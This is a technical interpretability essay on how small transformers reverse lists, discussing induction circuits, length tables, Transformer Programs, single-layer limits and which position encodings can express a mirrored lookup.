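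The theory predicts no difference between left and right, so the researchers attributed the gap to pretraining. They tested this explanation by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For copying, training sequences had up to 100 tokens, including both the list and the answer, and test sequences had 101 to 200. During training, they also added a random number to all positions so that the model learned to use every position encoding that would appear in the test.

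After fine-tuning, the gap largely disappeared. Accuracy on the longer sequences was perfect for reversing and forward copying lists without repeats, for one-step retrieval in both directions, and for retrieval from a query's first occurrence. It fell for reversing and forward copying lists with repeats and for retrieval from the last occurrence. Retrieval from the last occurrence matters for reversal because, in the list G, C, K, C, P, the first backward step from C has to start at the last C. With the mask in place, the network can compute at each position whether the token has occurred before, but not whether it will occur again.

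These experiments also give causal evidence for the circuit. To remove anti-induction, the researchers first ran the model while blocking each list position from passing information to the next one. They saved the values computed at each position, which now lacked information about the left neighbour. In a second run, whenever a position in the answer attended to its own token in the list, they substituted the saved value. The head could still attend to the right place, but it could no longer retrieve the left neighbour from there. They removed induction the same way, substituting keys instead of values.

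In the fine-tuned models, removing anti-induction reduced reversal accuracy to zero and had no effect on forward copying. Removing induction had the opposite effect. The pattern was weaker in the pretrained models. Fine-tuning on reversal also made answer tokens attend more to their own copies in the list, while fine-tuning on forward copying made them attend more to the following item. These results are good evidence that the fine-tuned model steps backward when no item repeats. But GPT-2 XL had a previous-token mechanism before fine-tuning, so it may reverse sequences differently from a small network trained from scratch.

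The same study trained small decoders from scratch on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and these matched the theory's predictions up to length 150. With rotary encodings, a relative scheme common in current language models, networks trained directly on reversal did not generalize perfectly to longer lists, but networks trained on a single backward step did. When fed its own answers one after another, a network trained on the single step reversed whole lists correctly. Since the one-step rule was sufficient, the difficulty with rotary encodings seems to have been learning the full task.

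### Numbered letters

An early anecdote from an online forum points to another way of using token matches. In a discussion of GPT-3's trouble with reversing words, one commenter reported fine-tuning GPT-Neo-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on strings of spaced letters followed by a colon and the same letters in reverse. Even after long training, the model did not pick up the pattern. The commenter then numbered the letters. For the list G, C, K, A, P, the format would look roughly like this:

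1 G 2 C 3 K 4 A 5 P : 5 P 4 A 3 K 2 C 1 G

With the numbers, the model learned the pattern right away.

With labels, the model can search for a token instead of a position. After writing the label 4, it needs the letter that follows the earlier 4, which is A. An induction head can find it because the letter is now to the right of the match. Each label in the answer is one less than the previous one, so the model can learn the order as a short table of number pairs, such as 5 to 4 and 4 to 3. The answer's first label, 5, is the length of the list, and the model can copy it from two places before the colon instead of computing it. Repeated letters cause no trouble, because two Ts in the same word have different labels.

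The commenter thought the model failed because position encodings make 18 tokens away and 19 tokens away hard to tell apart. Repeated letters could also have caused the failure. A random string of ten letters from a 26-letter alphabet contains a repeat about 86% of the time, so token matching would usually have been ambiguous. The direction of the lookup may have mattered too, since pretrained models are much better at finding the neighbour to the right. The report included no accuracy figures, and the commenter wasn't sure of the exact format, so the cause remains unclear. Success with labels doesn't show that the model could reverse the same letters without them.

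## The view that the network learns a separate lookup for each list length

Computing the mirrored position and stepping to the left neighbour are both single rules that work for lists of every length. A network trained only on lists of one to six items does not need such a rule. It could learn that in a five-item list output place 0 takes its item from position 4 and place 1 from position 3, and learn the source positions for six-item lists separately. This kind of lookup, called a length table, stores the source position separately for each combination of list length and output place. In a looser version of this view, the network has partial rules, each correct for some lengths or places, that together cover the training lists.

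Researchers have proposed separate lookups for each list length to explain their results, but nobody has yet identified them in the weights of a trained reverser. Zavoral and colleagues describe their networks' failures as length-based overfitting, in which a network fits the lengths in its training data instead of learning the operation. Huang and colleagues suggest that networks which fail on longer inputs may rely on heuristics that no short program can express. Friedman, Wettig and Chen provide the most detailed evidence in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). They trained transformers that convert exactly into Python code and concluded that the learned solutions might differ a good deal from human-written ones.

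### The size of the table

For lists of up to six items, the complete table is small:

| Length | Place 0 | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | | | | |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | | | | |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | | |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A list of length n adds a row with n entries, so a table for all lengths up to N has

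1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2

entries. That is 21 for lists of up to six items and 5,050 for lists of up to 100, the range on which Weiss and colleagues trained their networks.

A network could plausibly learn even 5,050 entries. The entries do not depend on the letters, and one list of length n uses all n entries in its row. If every length from 0 to 100 is equally common in training, about one list in a hundred uses any given row. The size of the table is therefore a weak argument against this view at the lengths used in most experiments.

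### When the formula is itself a table

A reverser compiled with Tracr contains a lookup table of this kind. The programmer writes the mirrored position as n − 1 − i, and the compiler converts the subtraction into a stored answer for each pair of list length n and output position i.

Over a small range, computing the mirrored position and looking it up can be the same thing. But the scalar pointer holds the length as a single number, while a one-hot network must learn the answers for each length separately. The pointer's coefficients also still apply at lengths missing from training, where the table's entries are untrained.

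Changing the stored length from 5 to 6 moves the attention one place to the right whether the network uses a scalar pointer or a table, so that test cannot distinguish them. Averaging the stored values for lengths 4 and 6 could. For output place 1, the sources at those lengths are positions 2 and 4. A scalar pointer would receive the number 5 and attend to position 3. A table would receive half of one slot and half of another, so there is no reason to expect it to return position 3.

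### Transformers that convert into Python

Friedman and colleagues call their networks Transformer Programs. Each is a transformer whose parts can only make discrete choices, so the researchers can print the whole trained network as code that gives the same outputs.

The residual stream holds a set of named variables, such as the token, the position and the output of each earlier head. In the basic kind of head, called categorical, every variable takes one of k values in one-hot form. The head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A matching table with k rows lists the single key value that each query value should attend to. The head attends to exactly one position, which is the nearest match if there are several and the start token if there are none. A second kind of head, called numerical, adds up numbers from all matching positions, so it can count.

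The MLPs are also lookup tables. Each takes two variables and returns one. If both inputs are categorical with k = 8 possible values, the table has 8 × 8 = 64 entries.

Gradient descent cannot directly adjust a choice between discrete options, so during training each choice is a set of probabilities, and the network runs on random samples from them. A temperature setting falls from 3.0 to 0.01, making the samples gradually less blended. At the end, the researchers keep the most probable option for every choice and write each matching table as a series of if-statements.

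One example of such a table is in a program that checks whether brackets match, where a first-layer head copies the token from the previous position. The head's code lists each case instead of subtracting 1: position 2 attends to position 1, position 3 to position 2, and so on up to position 15. Position 0 has no predecessor, and its row points to position 12, an entry that training did not penalize.

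A head whose queries and keys depend only on position can store the mirrored positions for only one list length. With a start token at position 0, the table for five items sends position 1 to 5, 2 to 4, 3 to 3, 4 to 2 and 5 to 1. For six items, position 1 must go to 6 instead, but the table can hold only one entry for each position. A network could use a separate head for each length, copy all the candidate items, and have a later layer select the right one for the length. Each head would then attend to the same positions whatever the length, whereas in a network that finds the source position before copying, attention would change with the length.

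### What the learned reverser looks like

Friedman and colleagues trained programs on the tasks from Weiss and colleagues. For reversal, the maximum sequence length was 8, including a start and an end token, so the lists had at most six items. They tried two or three layers, four or eight heads per layer, and two or four MLPs per layer, with five random starts for each combination. The best reversal program had three layers and eight heads per layer, half of them categorical and half numerical. It got 99.79% of output tokens right on held-out lists, or about one error in 480 tokens. (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, audited newly trained programs of this kind and found that their best reverser still failed on some short lists.)

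The high score doesn't reveal which procedure the network uses, because a complete lookup table for every length would score as well as a general rule. The held-out lists had the same range of lengths as the training lists, and the 16,000 training examples almost certainly covered all 21 pairs of length and position.

The size of the program is slightly more informative. It has 1,893 lines of Python, or 713 after the researchers removed unreachable branches and merged repeated cases. Both counts include library functions. The RASP solution has four lines and needs two layers with one head each. But the search selected networks for accuracy and included none with fewer than four heads per layer, so the size of the selected network does not prove that a smaller one would have failed.

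The reverser did not need numerical heads, since a version with only categorical parts, again with three layers and eight heads, scored 99.75%. That version could not have found the length by adding up a 1 for every item, as a numerical head can. Across all seven tasks, most first-layer categorical heads matched positions with positions and copied tokens, as they would in a network with a separate head for each length. But previous-token heads also fit this description, and the count does not separate reversal from the other tasks.

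Friedman and colleagues published the code of their reversal program, but the program they analyse in the paper sorts lists and contains rules of thumb. At early output positions, for example, one head attends to a 1 if the list contains one, which makes 1 a more likely answer. At later positions it attends to a 4 instead.

Rules like these are much less useful in reversal. A 1 anywhere in a list is evidence about how the sorted output starts, but in a list of random symbols, an item gives no information about the items at other positions, so a head that copies from the wrong position does no better than guessing. If the reverser relies on partial rules, they are probably about positions, such as a rule that gives the right source position for lists of five or six items and fails for shorter ones.

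### A short program that training did not find

Friedman and colleagues also wrote a reversal program by hand. Unlike the RASP version, it gets the length by having each position attend to the end token and copy that token's position. For the list G, C, K, A, P, the start token is at position 0, the items are at positions 1 to 5, and the end token is at position 6. An MLP subtracts each item's position from 6, which gives 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A second-layer head then attends to those positions and copies P, A, K, C and G.

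They describe this solution as working for sequences of all lengths, which is true of the code. In a Transformer Program, however, the MLP that does the subtraction is a lookup table whose size depends on the maximum length. With k = 8 it has 64 entries, of which 21 give the sources of list items, 12 apply to the start and end tokens, and 31 are for inputs that can never occur. The network has no slots for the extra positions in a longer list. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) makes the general point that Transformer Programs "are not designed to be size-invariant".

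Raising the maximum sequence length from 8 to 16 tokens also made most tasks moderately harder for Transformer Programs, and raising the vocabulary size from 8 to 16 as well made the tasks harder still. Ordinary transformers showed the same trend, but the programs' performance fell much further, and in the hardest setting the gap exceeded 50 percentage points. The programs were trained and tested on the same range of lengths, so the decline does not show that they failed to extend a rule to new lengths.

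A length table would have more to learn at 16 tokens, with 105 entries rather than 21, for lists of up to 14 items. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame optimisation instead, for two reasons. First, for many of the tasks, a person can write a Transformer Program with perfect accuracy that training fails to find, so the architecture is expressive enough. The second reason comes from an experiment on reversal with 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 16. They set parts of a two-layer network by hand to match the short program, started the others at random values, and trained it. They never set the MLP's internal weights or the final classifier by hand. The table gives the percentage of correct tokens in three runs.

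| Parts left random, besides the MLP's internal weights and the classifier | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| Variables the first head reads | 35.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| First head's matching table | 99.1 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| Variables the MLP reads | 95.1 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| Variables the second head reads | 17.1 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| Second head's matching table | 37.9 | 40.3 | 18.5 |
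| All parts | 23.2 | 23.6 | 24.1 |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that the network fails if even one part of either attention layer starts at random. The row for the first head's matching table does not fit this well, since one run reached 99.1% and the other two were close to the worst run of the fully prepared network. The other results support their conclusion. Training worked well when the MLP's inputs had to be learned, but badly when a head's variables or the second head's matching table had to be learned.

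Training could plausibly get stuck on the second head's table because the table has to match the MLP's code, and both are learned at the same time. The MLP could write any code for position 3, say 7, as long as the head's table sends 7 to position 3. Each head's table also has far more possible settings at the larger size, 16¹⁶ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) instead of 8⁸ (about 17 million).

The first row comes closest to direct evidence that training can produce a length table for reversal. The researchers set the attention parts by hand, and the MLP learned from examples which target goes with each pair of end position and own position. Two of the three runs were almost perfect, so the lookup was easy to learn. But the researchers had already arranged for the length to reach the MLP and for the second head to read its output, and an ordinary network has to learn those connections too.

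### Networks that resist translation into a program

Huang and colleagues translated ordinary small transformers into programs, counting a translation as successful if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. On eight of their algorithmic tasks, some networks handled inputs longer than those in training, and the team could translate these. The networks for the other three tasks did not handle longer inputs, and translation failed. Translation succeeded for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which networks handled longer inputs and for none of the three on which they did not.

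A failed translation fits the view that networks tied to their training lengths contain no short general program, but it is weak evidence for a length table. The program dialect allows an arbitrary function at each position, so a table that maps length and position to a source position could be a single line. A network with a clean table might therefore be easy to translate, and a failed translation would suggest something messier.

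The test also covered inputs of up to 150 tokens, although the training inputs had at most 50. A network with a perfect lookup table for the trained lengths would give more or less arbitrary answers on longer inputs, and a successful translation would have to reproduce those answers too. Running the same procedure only on trained lengths would be a fairer test for a table.

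## Whether reversal needs a separate step to find the length

The scalar pointer and the length table both use the list length, which an earlier layer supplies. A smaller network can do without that layer if every list has the same length. If the lengths vary, a single attention head in the same-length format cannot find the right item by position. The proof needs only two inequalities.

### One head and two list lengths

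Suppose a head's attention score s(i, j) depends only on the output place i and the input position j. For output place 0, the head can find the last item without knowing the list's length. If its scores rise steeply with position, for example s(0, j) = 10j, nearly all the attention goes to the highest position present, because positions beyond the end of the list don't exist and can't receive attention. In G, C, K, A, P that is position 4, which holds P. Adding T to the end makes it position 5, which holds T.

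This fails at place 1. In the five-item list the source is position 3, so s(1, 3) must be larger than s(1, 4). In the six-item list the source is position 4, so s(1, 4) must be larger than s(1, 3). Each score has the same value in both lists, so the model must reverse one of them incorrectly.

The same conflict arises at every output place i of 1 or more. For any length n greater than i, the head needs

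- s(i, n − 1 − i) > s(i, n − i) for a list of n items,
- s(i, n − i) > s(i, n − 1 − i) for a list of n + 1 items.

For place i, position n − i is correct in the longer list but off by one in the shorter list. For place 0, this is position n, which the shorter list doesn't have, so there is no conflict.

The result still holds after softmax, because the ratio of two attention weights is exp(s(i, j) − s(i, k)), which doesn't change when positions are added to the list. If position 3 gets twice the weight of position 4 in the five-item list, it also does in the six-item list. So in at least one of the two lists, the source receives no more than half of the attention.

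The conflict also occurs between lengths that are further apart. At place i, a head cannot be right for both of two lengths that differ by i or less, because the longer list's source position also exists in the shorter list, where it is a wrong answer. A head can therefore be right for at most every second length at place 1, every third at place 2, and one in 51 at place 50. Lists of 1 to 100 items give 5,050 pairs of length and place, and the best possible head gets 482 of them right, just under 10%.

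### What the proof assumes

The assumption about positions is stricter than necessary, because the scores can depend on the letters too. Positions 1, 3 and 4 hold C, A and P in both example lists, so any score computed from those letters is also the same in both. The argument only requires that neither the query nor the key contains information about the length. In the first layer, this is true of any encoding that numbers positions from the start, because each position's vector then holds only its own token and number. An encoding that counted from the end of the list would break this requirement. An end token doesn't help a single head, because it adds one more position to attend to but leaves the ratio between the attention weights on positions 3 and 4 unchanged.

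The proof also assumes that the network outputs whichever item gets the most weight, and that the item must arrive through this head. The second assumption need not hold for the middle item of an odd-length list, because that item is already in the right place and the residual stream can supply it without attention.

The decoder format has the same conflict. At position 7, the head must attend to position 2 for a five-item list and position 4 for a six-item list, but it can't score each position above the other. A decoder can avoid this by matching on the tokens it has already written, as the networks of Huang and colleagues do.

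### Several heads and an MLP

With two heads in the same layer, the model can solve place 1 without an earlier layer computing n. One head attends to the highest even position and the other to the highest odd position. In the five-item list, these are positions 4 and 3, which hold P and A. In the six-item list, they are positions 4 and 5, which hold P and T. The source is the lower position in both cases. If each head copies the position number along with the letter, the MLP that follows can compare the numbers and keep the letter from the lower position.

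In this scheme, place i needs i + 1 heads, each covering one of the last i + 1 positions. The number of heads stops growing about halfway along the longest list, because later places occur in fewer lengths and need only one head per length. Lists of up to six items need three heads, and lists of up to 100 need 50. The MLP also has to be wide enough to choose among that many letters. So a single layer can reverse lists despite the argument, but it needs more heads and a wider MLP as the maximum length grows, whereas a two-layer network needs only one head per layer at any length if its numbers are precise enough.

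A single head can in principle also avoid a separate length step by passing a blend of items to the MLP. Suppose the scores at place 1 rise by 1 with each position. Then the last item gets about 64% of the attention, the one before it 23%, and the one before that 9%. The source is always the item with the second-largest weight, so an MLP that could tell a 23% share from the others would recover it. This quickly gets difficult at later places. At place 10, with the same scores, the source's weight is below 0.01%. Flatter scores bring the weights closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart. If a letter appears twice, its shares add up, and the MLP can mistake the total for the share of a different position.

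For some other tasks no number of heads is enough. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024) constructs a reasoning task in which the outputs of any single-layer transformer on four chosen sequences are linearly dependent, so it gets at most three of the four right, while a two-layer transformer solves the task exactly. The corresponding claim about reversal is weaker. One layer is expensive for mixed lengths, and training may not find the expensive solution. (The one-layer encoder-decoders of Zavoral and colleagues, which reverse lists of their trained lengths almost perfectly, don't contradict this, because the encoder can collect the length before the decoder copies anything.)

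### The trained networks

Weiss and colleagues tested the layer count directly. Their lists had 0 to 100 items, with each length equally likely and each item drawn at random from 100 symbols. They used 50,000 lists for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The networks had a width of 256 (the size of each position's vector) and MLPs with 512 hidden units. For each architecture, the researchers trained four networks, one for each combination of two learning rates and two decay rates. Each network trained for 100 epochs without dropout.

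Besides the two-layer network that the RASP program calls for, the researchers trained one-layer networks. Some had one head, and others had two to keep the total number of heads the same while reducing the depth. The researchers doubled the width of the two-head networks because the heads in a layer share its width.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 256 | 99.9% |
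| 1 | 1 | 256 | 23.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 512 | 41.2% |

The best two-layer network reached 99.99% accuracy, or about five wrong symbols in a test set of roughly 50,000. The researchers removed a layer on six tasks, and reversal lost the most accuracy. Sorting lost less than one percentage point. Even the double-histogram task, which counts how many symbols share a frequency, still reached 40.5% with one layer of two heads and 83.5% with four heads.

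The networks fail less completely than the proof alone would suggest. A head that always outputs its most heavily weighted item, with random guesses for the rest, would score about 10% on these lists. Two such heads, with an MLP that always picked the better one, would score about 18%. In both cases, the trained networks did roughly twice as well as the corresponding score, so they were probably recovering some items from blends. A network that got the first 12 places right in every list and guessed the others would score about 23%, and one that got the first 23 places right would score about 41%. The averages don't show whether the trained networks' correct answers were concentrated in those early places.

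The experiment supports the view that a second layer makes reversal much easier to learn. It is weaker evidence that a second layer is necessary, because Weiss and colleagues tried at most two heads in one layer, and the alternating scheme needs 50 at this length.

### How the last position gives the length

Weiss and colleagues also plotted the attention weights of a trained two-layer network on the list a, b, c, d, e. The second-layer head attended to the mirrored positions, in the same diagonal pattern as the RASP program. The program's first-layer head spreads its attention evenly over the list, but the trained one favoured the last position. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network appears to compute the length differently from their program.

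Nothing in training pushed the network towards either pattern. Some networks were trained with an additional penalty for attention that differed from the RASP solution, but only on sorting, double histograms and listing symbols by frequency. According to the instructions for the published code, tech-srl's *rasp-exps* (2021), the reversal network was trained without this penalty. It is therefore an open question whether a network could be trained to find the length by averaging evenly in this task.

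Reading the last position is a natural alternative. The last item is at position n − 1, so a first-layer head that attends there and copies the position number, rather than the letter, writes n − 1 into the residual stream at every output place. At output place i, the copying head needs a query for position n − 1 − i, which is this number minus i, so the MLP isn't needed. The first-layer head can find the last position without knowing the length, using the same rising scores that solve output place 0.

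The attention doesn't have to fall entirely on the last position. If scores rise by 1 per position, the weights in a five-item list are about 1%, 3%, 9%, 23% and 64%, and the average position, counting from 0, is 3.45 instead of 4. For six items it is 4.43 instead of 5. The shortfall is a little over one half in both cases and settles at 0.58 for longer lists. The next layer can easily correct this constant error, and each additional item still raises the average by almost exactly 1.

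The program averages evenly, which gives 1/n, a signal that is much harder to use for long lists. The table compares it with two signals based on position numbers, which are divided by 100 so that all three fall between 0 and 1.

| Signal | Value for n items | Gap between 10 and 11 items | Gap between 100 and 101 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the marker at position 0 | 1/n | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
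| Average position number | (n − 1)/200 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Last position number | (n − 1)/100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For sequences of up to about ten items, the reciprocal of the length, 1/n, works as well as the last position. At 100 items, the gap between the reciprocals of neighboring lengths is a hundred times smaller than at ten, so the MLP that turns 1/n back into n has to be very steep for long sequences. Its input changes by 0.5 between one and two items but by only 0.0001 between 100 and 101, while its output changes by 1 in both cases. This is a plausible reason for training to settle on the last position, although Weiss and colleagues did not test it.

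*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) describes a more drastic version of the same dilution. It proves that the final representations of certain sequences that differ only in their last token move closer together as the sequences grow, until the difference is too small for the computer's number format to hold. Ordinary 32-bit numbers can easily represent a gap of 0.0001, so at 100 items the difficulty is more likely to be learning the steep function than storing its input.

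### What the attention map leaves unproven

The attention map is better evidence for the copying step than for the length step. Letters can move between positions only through attention, so when a network gives the right answers and one head attends to the right source at every output place, that head very probably does the copying. The map of the first-layer head shows where it attends but not whether it copies the position number, the letter, or both. The letter at the last position is the correct output for place 0, so some of the head's preference for that position might be unrelated to the length.

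An attention map of one five-letter list can't distinguish a scalar pointer from a length table, because both would attend to the same positions. The attention weights also don't measure influence, because a position with a small weight can still matter if its value vector is large.

General work on attention supports this caution. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) reviews evidence that attention weights don't always correspond to a model's behaviour, and treats whether attention explains that behaviour as an open question. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues that neither attention patterns nor any single weight matrix is enough to interpret a transformer. In its experiments, transformers trained on the same language of matched brackets learned different attention patterns.

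Testing for a separate length step requires changing the network's activations. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports such a test on a language model that uses the length of earlier strings in its prompt to predict where the next string should end. The researchers copied the activations at the closing marks of the earlier strings in one prompt into a run on a second prompt, whose strings had a different length. The model then ended its string at approximately the length used in the first prompt. This is strong evidence that the activations at the closing marks hold the length, which an attention map alone could not have provided.

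The equivalent test in a trained reverser is to save the first-layer head's output from a run on the six-item list and insert it into a run on the five-item list. If that output carries the length, the copying head at place 1 should attend to position 4 instead of position 3, and the network should write P instead of A. The test should leave out place 0, because its target would be position 5, which the five-item list doesn't have.

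A narrower intervention could show how the head gets the length. In a run on the five-item list, a researcher could change the position number that the head copies from the last item from 4 to 5, and leave its attention scores alone. The routes predict different results at place 1, where the copying head's target is normally position 3:

| Route to the length | Change in the target | Nearest position |
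|---|---|---|
| Last position only | 1 | 4 |
| 64% of the attention on the last position | 0.64 | 4 |
| Average of all position numbers | 0.4 | 3 |
| Average of the marker at position 0 | 0 | 3 |

The average of five numbers rises by 0.2, and the copying head uses twice the average. A useful control would be to replace the last letter but keep its position number, which should leave a positional copying head's attention unchanged. Weiss and colleagues published no interventions on their reversers, but their code includes the commands to retrain the networks and draw the attention maps, so the experiment would be easy to run.

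### Lists of a single length

The conflict arises only when lists differ in length. If every list has 16 items, place 1 always takes the item at position 14, so one head can implement the whole rule.

The one-layer, one-head network that Lippe trained on sixteen-digit lists is a clear example. The University of Amsterdam's *Tutorial 6*, the PyTorch original of that notebook, gives the full design. The network is an encoder with no causal mask and a width of 32, an eighth of the width that Weiss and colleagues used. It encodes positions with fixed sine and cosine waves, and its lists contain random digits from 0 to 9. It trained for at most ten passes through 50,000 lists. Its test accuracy was 100.00% to two decimal places, which allows at most eight wrong digits among 160,000.

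Lippe warns elsewhere in the notebook that attention weights may not reflect what a model does. He still accepts this network's attention map, which peaks at the mirrored positions, as an explanation because the network has only one layer and one head. That seems right, because a digit from another position can reach the output only through that head. The residual stream carries only the digit already at each position.

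Gopalani and Hu provide a second case, in the decoder format. Every list has 16 items, and they also found the attention map interpretable. They drew each item at random from 16 symbols, so the chance that a list has no repeats is about one in a million. Matching on the current token alone would therefore have failed often, while a lookup by position would have worked every time because the length is fixed. The hand-written word reverser of Mehta and colleagues also takes prompts of a fixed length, so it can work with one head and no MLP.

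The comparison between Lippe's network and the one-layer networks of Weiss and colleagues isn't controlled, because their alphabets, maximum lengths and widths all differ. A fairer test would be to retrain Lippe's network on equal numbers of lists of each length from 1 to 16. A head that always took its most heavily weighted item could then get 50 of the 136 combinations of length and position right. Guessing among the ten digits for the rest would bring its score to about 43%. A much higher score would mean that the MLP was separating blended items, while a drop from 100% to about 43% would show the effect of varying the length alone.

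## Which position encodings can express a mirrored lookup

In the list G, C, K, A, P, every output has a different offset, but the output position i and its source position j always add up to 4 (0 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 2). In the same-length format, i + j is always n − 1. In the decoder format, the writing position and the source position add up to 2n − 1, which is 9 for five items. A reversing head therefore needs an attention score that depends on the sum i + j, whereas a copying head needs one that depends on the difference j − i. Most position encodings suit the difference, but how well they suit the sum varies and depends heavily on whether all lists have the same length.

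### Sinusoidal encodings

The sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer marks position p with pairs of numbers, sin ωp and cos ωp, one pair for each of several frequencies ω. Take one pair, and write c for the sum n − 1. The score a reversing head needs is

cos(ω(i + j − c)),

which has its maximum of 1 at j = c − i, the mirrored position. The addition formulas for sine and cosine turn it into four products:

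Sinusoidal position encodings can express a mirrored lookup. In a sequence of fixed length, mirrored positions i and j sum to a constant c, so the score cos(ω(i + j − c)) reaches its maximum when j mirrors i. This score expands to −cos ωc · sin ωi · sin ωj + sin ωc · sin ωi · cos ωj + sin ωc · cos ωi · sin ωj + cos ωc · cos ωi · cos ωj. Each term is a constant times a sine or cosine of ωi and a sine or cosine of ωj, so an attention head can compute the score as the dot product of a query and a key.

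Each product has one number from the encoding of i, one from the encoding of j, and a coefficient that depends only on c. This is a bilinear form, and an attention head computes exactly such forms from its query and key matrices:

```
                     ( −cos ωc   sin ωc )   ( sin ωj )
( sin ωi   cos ωi )  (                  )   (        )
                     (  sin ωc   cos ωc )   ( cos ωj )
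```

The matrix has determinant −1, so it is a reflection. For a head that attends δ places back, the score is cos(ω(i − j − δ)), and the same steps give a matrix with rows (cos ωδ, sin ωδ) and (−sin ωδ, cos ωδ), which has determinant 1 and is a rotation. If the encodings are points around a circle, copying rotates the circle by a fixed angle, while reversal flips it so that the positions run in the opposite direction.

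For the five-item list, c is 4. With ω = 1 (angles in radians), cos 4 is −0.654 and sin 4 is −0.757, so the matrix has rows (0.654, −0.757) and (−0.757, −0.654). The encoding of output place 1 is (0.841, 0.540). Multiplying it by the matrix gives (0.141, −0.990), which is the encoding of position 3. The scores follow from the dot products with the five keys:

| Input position | 0 (G) | 1 (C) | 2 (K) | 3 (A) | 4 (P) |
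|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0 | 0.841 | 0.909 | 0.141 | −0.757 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.540 | −0.416 | −0.990 | −0.654 |
| Score | −0.99 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Attention weight, scores × 10 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 1% | 98% | 1% |

One frequency is enough for five items but not for a much longer list. With ω = 1, the score repeats about every 6.3 positions, so an item six places from the source scores 0.96, well above the source's direct neighbours. Adding a second frequency of 0.56 fixes this, because its cosine for the same item is −0.97. Han, Chai and Wang (2026) make this argument for fixed offsets in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*. If the frequencies share no common period, only the target offset brings every cosine to its maximum at once. The argument works equally well for a fixed sum.

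Slow frequencies do little to separate neighbours. Lippe's network has a width of 32, which gives it 16 pairs. If all 16 counted equally, the source would score 16 and each neighbour 15.3, so a neighbour would get half as much attention as the source. Training can sharpen the attention by giving the fast pairs more weight or by scaling up all the scores.

Lippe's lists all had the same length, so c was always 15 and the reflection was a constant matrix that one head could store. The network's attention map is consistent with a reflection, although other weights could produce the same map.

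For lists of different lengths no constant matrix will do. In a six-item list, the matrix for c = 4 still sends place 1 to position 3, while the source is now position 4. Suppose an earlier head has copied the last position's encoding, (sin ωc, cos ωc), to every output place. The copying head at place i needs a query equal to the encoding of position c − i:

sin ω(c − i) = sin ωc · cos ωi − cos ωc · sin ωi

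cos ω(c − i) = cos ωc · cos ωi + sin ωc · sin ωi

Every term multiplies a value that depends on the length n by a value that depends on the position i, but a query matrix can only take weighted sums of its inputs. The MLP between the two heads therefore has to combine n with i for each frequency the copying head uses. The scalar pointer doesn't need this step because subtracting plain numbers is linear.

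Very slow frequencies are a partial exception. When ω is small, sin ωp is almost equal to ωp, so a slow pair behaves like a plain position number. With ω = 0.01 and lists of up to ten items, a query built only by adding puts the peak within 0.04 places of the source. But the source's score is only about 0.00005 higher than its neighbours' scores, so the head has to multiply its scores by roughly 200,000 to get a gap of 10. A network could learn this, but the MLP route seems easier.

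### Learned absolute encodings

A learned absolute encoding gives each position a separate, unconstrained vector. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are positions, a head can produce any table of scores s(i, j), including the mirrored pattern for one length. The mirrored pattern alone needs far fewer dimensions, since the reflection above uses two for a short list. With mixed lengths, the table still has only one entry for each pair of positions, so a single head can't resolve the conflict between five-item and six-item lists.

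Learned vectors may come to resemble the sinusoidal ones. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* plots the learned position vectors of a small language model and finds that they form a helix. The author presumes that this lets the model shift by a few places using the same transformation at every position. A helix is a circle with steady movement along an axis. In principle, the circle could also supply the pair of numbers that a reflection needs, and the movement along the axis could supply a plain position number for subtracting.

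Learned encodings fail outside the trained range because position vectors that never appear in training get no gradient. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, show that these vectors stay at their random starting values or, with weight decay, shrink towards zero. They trained a single head to copy the token a fixed distance back, on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With learned encodings, its accuracy was 100% in that range and about 7% beyond it, where guessing gives 5%. Interpolating the table of vectors, reusing the last trained vector and rescaling the position numbers all left accuracy at chance. Han and colleagues explain why reusing the last vector fails when the target moves. All the later positions then have the same key, so their scores tie exactly.

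If a network in the same-length format has trained on lists of up to five items, its vector for position 5 is untrained. In a six-item list, output place 0 has to attend to that position and output place 5 has to attend from it, so the untrained vector affects both outputs. A first-layer head that reads the length from the last position also reads this vector, which can make the other four outputs wrong.

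An early remedy, in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), was to give the items in each training sequence random increasing position numbers from a larger range, so that large numbers are no longer new at test time. This makes reversal harder. Five items might get the numbers 2, 5, 6, 10 and 14. The outer pair then adds up to 16 and the inner pair to 15, so neither the reflection nor a subtraction finds the source directly, and the network would first have to work out each item's rank.

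### Relative biases

A relative bias adds to each attention score a number that depends only on the offset between the two positions, so a given offset gets the same bias anywhere in the sequence. The T5 language model learns a separate number for each offset or group of offsets. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) instead subtracts a fixed amount for each position of distance.

A single head of this kind cannot reverse even lists of one fixed length. Consider the decoder format at positions 7 and 8:

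- Position 7 writes K and needs offset 5. It can also see offset 7, which leads to G. So offset 5 must score higher than offset 7.
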